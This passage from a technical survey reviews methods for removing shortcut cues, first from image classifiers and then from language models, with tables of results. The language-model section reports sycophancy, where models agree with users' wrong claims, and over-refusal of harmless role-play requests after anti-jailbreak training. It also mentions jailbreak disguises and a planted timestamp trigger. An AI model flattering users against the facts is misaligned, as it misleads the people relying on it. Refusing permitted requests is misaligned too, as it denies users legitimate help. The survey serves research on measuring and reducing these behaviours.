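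The researchers compared RR-ClArC with A-ClArC, P-ClArC and Right for the Right Reasons (*RRR*), an older penalty that uses masks. They used four cues and three types of network:

- extra brightness in X-rays of hands, where the task was to estimate age;
- a message hidden in the least significant bits of skin images, which people can barely see;
- a timestamp on ImageNet pictures of tench, a type of fish;
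- collars in CelebA, which the networks took as evidence that a person was not blond.

The table shows their results averaged over the three networks. In the first three tests, every picture had an inserted cue. The collar test used natural photographs of people with collars.

| Repair | Brightness | Hidden message | Timestamp | Collar | Clean pictures, all four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 51.5% | 49.9% | 66.5% | 80.9% |
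| RRR | 49.1% | 57.5% | 55.9% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| P-ClArC | 61.1% | 46.2% | 59.6% | 60.1% | 69.5% |
| A-ClArC | 60.2% | 62.4% | 64.7% | 71.3% | 79.2% |
| RR-ClArC | 74.1% | 67.9% | 65.8% | 81.8% | 79.1% |

A-ClArC raised accuracy on pictures with the cue in all 12 combinations of cue and network, by 11 points on average, and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 1.7 points. RR-ClArC raised accuracy with the cue by almost 19 points and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about as much as A-ClArC did. It scored highest, or tied for highest, on pictures with the cue in every combination.

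P-ClArC gave inconsistent results, raising accuracy on images with the cue in eight combinations and lowering it in four. One network trained on skin images fell from 84.2% to 19.7% accuracy on clean images, the kind of damage that Bareeva and colleagues describe.

The researchers conclude that RRR works only for cues in a definite place. The averages support this less clearly than the researchers suggest, because RRR gained about six points for both the timestamp and the hidden message. It failed most clearly with brightness.

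Several details of this comparison favour RR-ClArC. Its developers ran the tests, and they tuned λ, which A-ClArC doesn't have. The A-ClArC version added the cue to activations, so the results don't show how pasting pixels would have performed. According to an appendix to *From Hope to Safety*, the researchers also added timestamps to 0.1% of pictures from all classes and relabelled them "tench", so the timestamp was partly a planted trigger, not just a cue that accompanied correctly labelled pictures.

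RR-ClArC can correct a single class. A model shouldn't use a timestamp to identify a tench, but similar features help it to identify a digital clock or a scoreboard. A-ClArC and P-ClArC lowered accuracy on such classes, while RR-ClArC did not when the researchers penalised only the response for "tench". For one network, the penalty in RR-ClArC increased training time by about 20% and the one in RRR by 73%, whereas A-ClArC took no longer than ordinary fine-tuning.

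### Giving more weight to examples that break the pattern

If the data already contain some exceptions, such as malignant lesions with patches, a developer can give them more weight in training. Group Distributionally Robust Optimization (*Group DRO*), which several of the earlier benchmarks included, gives more weight to whichever group (a combination of class and cue) has the highest loss. It can also add *C*/√*n* to the loss of a group with *n* examples, where the developer chooses *C*. With *C* = 1, this adds 0.35 to the loss of a group of eight and 0.05 to the loss of a group of 392.

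Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) is quicker because it retrains only the network's last layer, using equal numbers of examples from every group. It assumes that the earlier layers have already learned the core features and that the last layer merely gives the cue too much weight.

Rebalancing the data and penalising use of the cue leave no traces of editing in the images. But both need labels for the cue and examples of every combination of cue and class, so unlike pasting, they can't correct the patch shortcut in the ISIC data.

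A few exceptions may not be enough either, because a large network can memorise them and still use the cue for everything else. Group DRO therefore needs strong limits on the size of the network's weights, and DFR works better with examples that the network hasn't trained on.

### Editing pictures until the model changes its answer

*Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (CFKD) also creates missing combinations, but nobody has to identify the cue first. It has four steps:

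1. An image generator alters each training picture slightly until the model changes its answer.
2. A teacher, normally a human expert, decides whether the correct class has really changed.
3. If it hasn't, the altered picture joins the training data with its original label.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on the larger dataset.

Suppose a model uses a bold watermark as a sign that a person is smiling. The generator may make the watermark bolder on an unsmiling face, and the model will then classify the face as "smiling". The teacher labels the picture "not smiling" because the mouth hasn't changed, and CFKD adds it to the training data with that label. This is counter-bias augmentation in which the model's mistakes determine what to add. If the generator changes the mouth instead, the teacher accepts the new class and CFKD discards the picture.

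This approach requires a trained image generator and a lot of checking. With four altered versions of each of 1,000 pictures, the teacher has to judge 4,000 images.

### A comparison with very few exceptions

Delzer and Bender compared five of these repairs in their April 2026 reproducibility study. They used five sources of images:

| Dataset | Task | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is a small square dark or bright? | Background brightness |
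| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | How opaque a watermark is |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain cancer? | Colours typical of one hospital |
| Follicles | Is an ovarian follicle growing? | Its size |

The first four datasets each had two versions. In the two-sided version, each class had its own value of the cue in 98% of its images. In the one-sided version, one class was split evenly between the cue values and the other had the same value in 98% of its images. Each version had 800 training images and 200 validation images, so a rare combination of class and cue had eight training examples and two validation examples. Follicles, with 1,507 images, kept its natural proportions.

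The researchers trained one ResNet-18 network on each version and applied each repair to that network. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and cue. All methods except CFKD received the true cue labels.

| Dataset | No repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two-sided | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
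| Squares, one-sided | 68.1% | 73.9% | 77.1% | 85.2% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Smiling, two-sided | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Smiling, one-sided | 59.4% | 58.2% | 64.0% | 65.6% | 80.5% | 86.6% |
| Blond, two-sided | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Blond, one-sided | 76.2% | 76.9% | 77.2% | 77.1% | 78.6% | 87.2% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |
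| Camelyon17, two-sided | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Camelyon17, one-sided | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Mean | 64.7% | 68.8% | 71.3% | 75.2% | 78.9% | 84.1% |
| Mean worst-group accuracy | 22.3% | 35.8% | 48.4% | 47.9% | 60.5% | 63.4% |

CFKD was the most consistent method, with the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets. Its lead over RR-ClArC was smaller for worst-group accuracy, about three points on average. It failed on one-sided Camelyon17, where worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender couldn't find the cause, because only a specialist could tell whether the altered tissue was realistic.

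The comparison put DFR at a disadvantage. The researchers gave every repair the same data, so DFR had to reuse training images, usually 32 in all. Most of the networks already classified those images perfectly, which left almost no error to correct. DFR came second on Follicles, where it had 372 images and the network had classified only 81.6% of them correctly beforehand. The researchers also applied Group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut, although developers normally use it from the start of training.

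CFKD, by contrast, used a network trained on balanced data in place of the human teacher, so it benefited indirectly from many more exceptions than the other methods had. Sidney Bender, one of the study's two authors, was also the lead author of the paper that introduced CFKD. Neither fact invalidates the results, but a test by an independent team using human teachers would be stronger.

Delzer and Bender didn't test A-ClArC because it is almost identical to P-ClArC mathematically, and because some of their cues, such as gender, have no natural "absent" value. P-ClArC's scores are a poor substitute, since the two methods gave very different results in *From Hope to Safety*. Part of that difference may be due to fine-tuning, which Delzer and Bender used after P-ClArC but the earlier study didn't. CFKD's good results support adding the missing combinations, but they don't show how well pasting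 the cue would have done on the same data.

### When nobody has labelled the cue

Developers rarely have a cue label for every image, so Delzer and Bender repeated the experiment with labels from SpRAy on the five datasets where it had produced usable ones. The table shows group accuracy averaged over those five datasets.

| Repair | True labels | SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | 69.6% | 65.7% |
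| Group DRO | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| CFKD (needs no cue labels) | 85.0% | 85.0% |

The average losses are modest, but they exclude the four datasets on which SpRAy failed and average out large changes in both directions. RR-ClArC fell from 79.8% to 68.8% on Follicles, which is worse than no repair, but rose from 79.6% to 86.8% on two-sided Squares. The SpRAy labels for Squares were almost perfect, so better labels can't explain that rise.

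### Choosing settings with two examples

Delzer and Bender trace much of this instability to the validation data. A developer typically tries many settings, such as the layer or the strength of a penalty, and keeps the one that does best on validation images. If the validation set has only two images of a rare combination, accuracy on that combination can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that gets 30% of such images right has a 9% chance of getting both right, so a developer who tried 50 such models would expect four or five to score 100%.

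In several experiments, choosing a model by its results on validation images did not give the best test results. On one-sided CelebA Blond, P-ClArC did best on validation images when applied after the first layer but best on test images after the sixth. For RR-ClArC on two-sided CelebA Smiling with SpRAy labels, the researchers chose a model that scored 57.0% on the test. The repair had worked better in another of the top 20 candidates, which would have come close to the 68.7% reached with true labels.

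Group DRO and DFR were affected less because they have few settings to choose. The researchers mostly used default settings for CFKD and decided when to stop by checking how often the teacher agreed that an altered picture had changed class.

Pasting doesn't remove this problem. A developer can paste the cue into validation images to create the rare combination, but a model that recognises pasted copies could do well on those images while still relying on the natural cue. A few dozen natural exceptions may therefore be more valuable for choosing between repaired models than for training them.

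### Which repair suits which case?

The choice depends mostly on whether the cue can be isolated and how many natural exceptions exist.

| Repair | What it needs | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard images with the cue | Cue labels | The cue is rare and data are plentiful | The model never learns to ignore the cue |
| Paint over the cue | Masks and a filling program | The artefact is small and unlikely to appear in use | As above, plus traces of editing |
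| Paste the cue into other classes | Cut-out copies and the cue's rate in each class | The artefact is easy to copy, especially if some classes never have it | The model distinguishes pasted copies from natural ones |
| A-ClArC in activations | Examples with and without the cue, and fine-tuning | The cue has no clear outline | A wrong direction, or harm to classes that need the feature |
| P-ClArC | Examples with and without the cue | Retraining is impractical | Loss of useful features |
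| R-ClArC | As for P-ClArC, plus a rule for when to apply it | The same feature misleads for one class and helps for another | The rule misses some cases |
| Penalty on masked regions | Masks and retraining | The cue stays within a definite area | Little effect on cues that cover the whole picture |
| RR-ClArC | Examples with and without the cue, fine-tuning and reliable validation data | The cue is spread out, or only one class needs correcting | Results vary greatly with the settings |
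| Group DRO | Cue labels for all training images, and exceptions in every class | Natural exceptions are plentiful | The model memorises the exceptions |
| DFR | A balanced set, preferably new to the model | The core features are already learned and time is short | No effect if the model already fits that set |
| CFKD | An image generator and a reliable teacher | Exceptions are scarce or the cue is unknown | High cost, and unrealistic edits that are hard to detect |

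## Does the same method work for language models?

Language models, like image classifiers, can learn shortcut cues from their training data. The cue may be a phrase, a format or an opinion the user states. The method adds the cue to examples where it suggests a wrong answer, and leaves the correct answer unchanged. Most tests of this idea concern *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts.

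### An opinion attached to true and false claims

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, studied Flan-PaLM, a family of Google models with 8 to 540 billion parameters. They wrote 2,500 obviously false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, and asked the models whether they agreed. All but the smallest model disagreed nearly every time. When the prompt added that the user was a mathematics professor who agreed with the sum, the models tended to agree too.

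To fix this, the researchers built claims from 17 public datasets of labelled text. For example, one dataset labels "this movie is great" as positive, which gives a true claim and a false one. A program then chose at random whether the user agreed with the claim.

| Claim | User's opinion | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| "This movie is great" is positive | Agrees | Agree |
| "This movie is great" is positive | Disagrees | Agree |
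| "This movie is great" is not positive | Agrees | Disagree |
| "This movie is great" is not positive | Disagrees | Disagree |

Copying the user and contradicting the user each give the correct answer in two of the four rows, which is no better than guessing. The user's opinion therefore doesn't help predict the answer, just as a patch doesn't help predict the class when it is equally common in both classes. If the researchers had used only the two rows in which the user is wrong, contradicting the user would always have been correct, and the models could have learned to do that instead.

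The researchers also removed every claim that a model misclassified when the prompt contained no opinion. If a model can't distinguish true claims from false ones, the correct answers are effectively random to it, and it may learn to answer at random whenever a user states an opinion. One 62-billion-parameter model answered almost all the false sums correctly with this filter but behaved erratically without it.

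After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, the larger models rejected nearly all the false sums, whatever the user said, even though the training data contained no mathematics. Fine-tuning had a weaker effect on questions with no correct answer, such as political ones, where the models matched the user's opinion 4.7% to 10.0% less often. The improvement was larger on tests whose prompts resembled the training template. Training for longer than 1,000 steps gradually made the models more sycophantic again on these questions.

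The smallest model ended up agreeing with every false sum. Wei and colleagues suggest that it couldn't tell whether the claims were true, so the filter kept only those the model had guessed correctly.

The repair did little harm to general ability. Scores on two general tests, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks), changed by −1.6 to +0.6 points, compared with −3.6 to +0.7 points after the same amount of ordinary instruction training.

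However, every sum in the test was false, so a model that always disagreed would have scored 100%. Wei and colleagues considered adding true sums, but in early trials the models couldn't reliably identify them even without an opinion in the prompt.

### Training for the same answer with and without the cue

Wei's method needs a correct answer for every training example. *Bias-augmented consistency training* uses the model's own answer instead. It comes from Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, and has three steps:

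1. Ask the model a question without the cue, and record its reasoning and answer.
2. Add the cue to the question, for example a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. Choose the suggested option at random, so that it is sometimes correct.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded response to the question with the cue.

This training doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer, but it also teaches the model to keep its wrong answers, even when the user suggests the right one.

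Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo this way on 10,000 examples, plus 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve its general ability. The only cue in training was an answer suggested by the user. They tested this cue and eight others on tasks that weren't in the training data. As a control, they fine-tuned the same model on its own answers to questions without cues.

Most rows below show how many percentage points more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. The rows for "Are you sure?" and the order of answers show how often the model changed its answer.

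| Cue | Original model | Control | Trained with the suggested-answer cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Model has to explain a wrong answer inserted as its own | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| A worked example in the prompt has the wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
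| A black square marks an option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| A bet's outcome suggests the wrong judgement of it | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Order of the two answers being compared | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The effect of the training cue fell by 86%, and the average effect of the other cues fell by 37%. Some of this came from the extra fine-tuning alone, since the control also improved by 12% on the untrained cues. Still, the transfer is better than in Alavi's experiment with images of cats and dogs, where randomising four cues left the network relying heavily on four others.

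Variety in the training cue mattered, as it does with pasted patches. The researchers used 64 paraphrases of the suggestion. Training with a single wording reduced the average effect of the untrained cues by only 20%.

The training barely changed the effect of answer order. Chua and colleagues point out that this cue has no text for the model to ignore, and that they couldn't train against it directly because every list of answers has some order. The training also didn't make the model more consistent across different wordings of the same question.

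Accuracy on questions without cues fell slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%, but the control fell to 61.1%, so the cue probably wasn't responsible. Performance on an instruction-following test did not fall. Accuracy dropped most clearly on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistake exactly, from 52.4% to 45.0%. The model seems to have learned to ignore some text it should have used.

### Newer models and internal activations

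Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, repeated the method on five newer models. They also tried a version that trains the model's internal activations to be the same with and without the cue. Its loss is

$$L = \operatorname{mean}_{t,l}\,\lVert h_{t,l}(\text{prompt with cue}) - h^{0}_{t,l}(\text{clean prompt})\rVert^2$$

where *h* is the model's activations at position *t* in the text and layer *l*, and *h*⁰ is the original model's activations. The average covers only the text that both prompts share at the end. Unlike A-ClArC, this needs no estimate of the cue's direction, because each pair of prompts shows what the cue changes.

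The table gives the share of questions on which the model avoided a wrong answer suggested by the user, followed by its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions.

| Model | Avoids suggestion: original | Output training | Activation training | MMLU: original | Output training | Activation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
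| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

Training on outputs helped all five models and lowered their MMLU scores by at most 1.2 points. The gain was much smaller for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already the least sycophantic. That model, a May 2025 version, is also the newest of the five, so these results don't show how much models released in 2026 would gain.

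The two versions work differently. In Gemma 3 4B, training on outputs made the model's activations with and without the cue less alike, even though its answers became more alike. The model may therefore still detect the user's opinion but no longer act on it.

The recorded answers need to come from the model itself. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini's MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it became more sycophantic.

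They also used the method against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as a role-play. On one test, training on outputs cut the share of disguised harmful requests that Gemini fulfilled from 67.8% to 2.9%. But Gemini also answered fewer of the harmless requests written in a similar style, 73.1% instead of 98.1%.

The model may refuse harmless requests unnecessarily because disguises appeared at unequal rates in refused and answered requests. Irpan and colleagues kept only training examples in which the model refused the plain request, so every disguise in the data came with a refusal. A model could learn to refuse any disguised request. Adding the same disguises to harmless requests, with helpful answers, would even out the rates. Irpan and colleagues didn't try this, but they expect that mixing in suitable harmless examples would reduce these refusals.

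### Ignoring a suggestion or judging it

A user's opinion is sometimes correct, whereas a coloured patch gives no information about a mole. Suppose a model alone answers 80% of questions correctly and its users' suggestions are right 90% of the time. A model that ignored the suggestions would then score ten percentage points lower than one that followed them. The ideal model would give more weight to a user who reports a measurement than to one who is guessing.

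These experiments don't test that ability, because Wei, Chua and Irpan didn't measure how their models responded to correct suggestions. They used wrong suggestions or, in some of Wei's tests, questions with no correct answer. On the tests with wrong suggestions, a model that had learned to reject every suggestion would look fully repaired. Chua and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the suggestions at random in training. Irpan and colleagues describe training prompts in which the user prefers a wrong answer. If the user's preferred answer was always wrong, a model could learn to rule it out, which would raise its chance of guessing correctly on a four-option question from 25% to 33%.

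*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) makes this objection in its title and cites a 2026 paper by Africa and Mani, *Consistency training can entrench misalignment*. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk. The method spreads the model's behaviour on clean prompts to other prompts, so it would spread unsafe behaviour too. They therefore trained against jailbreaks using only requests that the model had refused in their plain form.

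### Adding jargon and padding to rejected answers

Developers often train a language model using a *preference model*, which scores its answers. The preference model learns from pairs of answers in which people chose the better one. If the chosen answers happen to contain more lists or technical terms, the preference model may reward those features even when they don't improve an answer.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 such pairs. When only one answer in a pair was formatted as a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time.

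Their fix starts with pairs in which neither answer has the feature. GPT-4o rewrites the rejected answer to add it, and the label stays the same. If the feature is jargon, for example, the model trains on pairs in which the plain answer is preferred to the one full of jargon. The researchers fine-tuned four preference models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each feature.

They tested the models on 100 questions per feature. Each question came with two versions of an answer that differed mainly in that feature. In the table, "preference" is how often the models chose the version with more of the feature, and "disagreement" is how often their choice differed from that of most human judges. Both columns show the change after the repair, in percentage points.

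| Feature | Preference | Disagreement | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| List structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but all the improvement came from vagueness and jargon. The models initially favoured lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often, so there was no excess to remove. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the small increases in disagreement elsewhere as overcorrection.

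The design makes overcorrection likely because the feature is added only to rejected answers. In 1,000 pairs where only one answer has jargon, the jargon answer would naturally be chosen 544 times and rejected 456 times, so 88 more rejections would balance the two. The jargon training set instead had 750 new pairs in which the jargon answer was rejected, along with 250 ordinary examples. Each new pair lowers the model's score for jargon, even after that score reaches zero. Adding jargon to some chosen answers as well would help offset this.

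GPT-4o edited only the rejected answers, so its rewriting could also have left traces in them. But a penalty on GPT-4o's style probably doesn't explain the results, because in the test GPT-4o rewrote both versions.

Scores on RewardBench, a general test of preference models, hardly changed. The researchers didn't check whether training against one feature reduces reliance on another. They did train against length, jargon and vagueness together, which reduced disagreement on all three and lowered RewardBench scores by about 0.9% on average.

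Blocking the cue inside a preference model, as P-ClArC does in image classifiers, has given uneven results. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), researchers removed the internal direction separating agreement with the user from disagreement, then measured how often a wrong suggestion led five models to err where they had been right. The rate fell in 17 of 20 combinations of model and test, in one case from 36.5% to 16.0%, but in another it rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. They also measured how often a *correct* suggestion helped a model that had been wrong, which the sycophancy experiments above did not check.

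### Finding cues in text

All these researchers chose their cues in advance. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for cues in text classification. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program that returns true or false for any text. The system counts how often each pattern occurs with each label and keeps the patterns whose link to a label also holds in a second part of the data.

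It then runs the reverse of an insertion test to check whether the classifier uses the pattern. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning, another model checks the edit, and the system measures how much the classifier's prediction changes.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied the method to BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BERT used nine of the ten patterns that were linked to a label, and RoBERTa used six. One pattern raised the odds of "contradiction" tenfold, but neither model used it.

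On film reviews, the system found patterns that predicted the label well, but the predictions did not change when GPT-4o removed any of the 13 patterns that the system could test. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this. The patterns were words of praise or criticism, which express the sentiment the classifier is meant to judge, and the edits kept that sentiment.

The repairs mostly rebalanced or reweighted existing examples instead of adding cues. BERT's accuracy rose from about 52% to 65% on HANS, a test for detecting classifiers that judge sentence pairs by the words they share. On a collection of online comments, BERT's worst-group accuracy in detecting abuse rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while its average accuracy fell by 1.6 points. An earlier study that used hand-labelled groups had reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1%. No single repair gave the best results on both tasks.

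UNMASK could also support counter-bias augmentation. Its programs can count the cue in each class and confirm that an edit really added it.

### Why text is harder than images

Pasting a patch onto an image of a mole doesn't change the mole, but adding one word to a sentence can reverse its meaning. In the data that Ravuru and Srivastava used, "never" is a cue for contradiction. A developer can't simply insert it into pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. "The man is resting" follows from "The man is asleep", but "The man is never resting" does not. The developer has to write a new pair, such as "The man never sleeps indoors" and "The man never sleeps in his bedroom", where the second sentence still follows.

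A language model can write such examples in bulk, but someone has to check them. When Ravuru and Srivastava audited 100 edits that their system had accepted, 94 had kept the correct label. Some features can't be separated from quality. For example, vaguer answers are usually less useful, so training a preference model to score them lower is partly correct. The model should give such a feature the same weight that people give it, which may not be zero.

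Cues in text also have no fixed form. A user can hint at an opinion in too many ways for a developer to collect them all the way they could collect stickers. UNMASK can find words, lengths and formatting, but it misses topics and styles that no short program can recognise.

Finally, a chatbot's replies don't fall into a fixed set of classes, so a developer has no "other classes" to add the cue to. Each method above uses a substitute. Wei and colleagues turned labelled texts into claims that are either true or false, Bharadwaj and colleagues used chosen and rejected answers, and Chua and colleagues used the model's own answers without the cue. Only the last method extends easily to long, open-ended replies, and it works only as well as the model's original answers.
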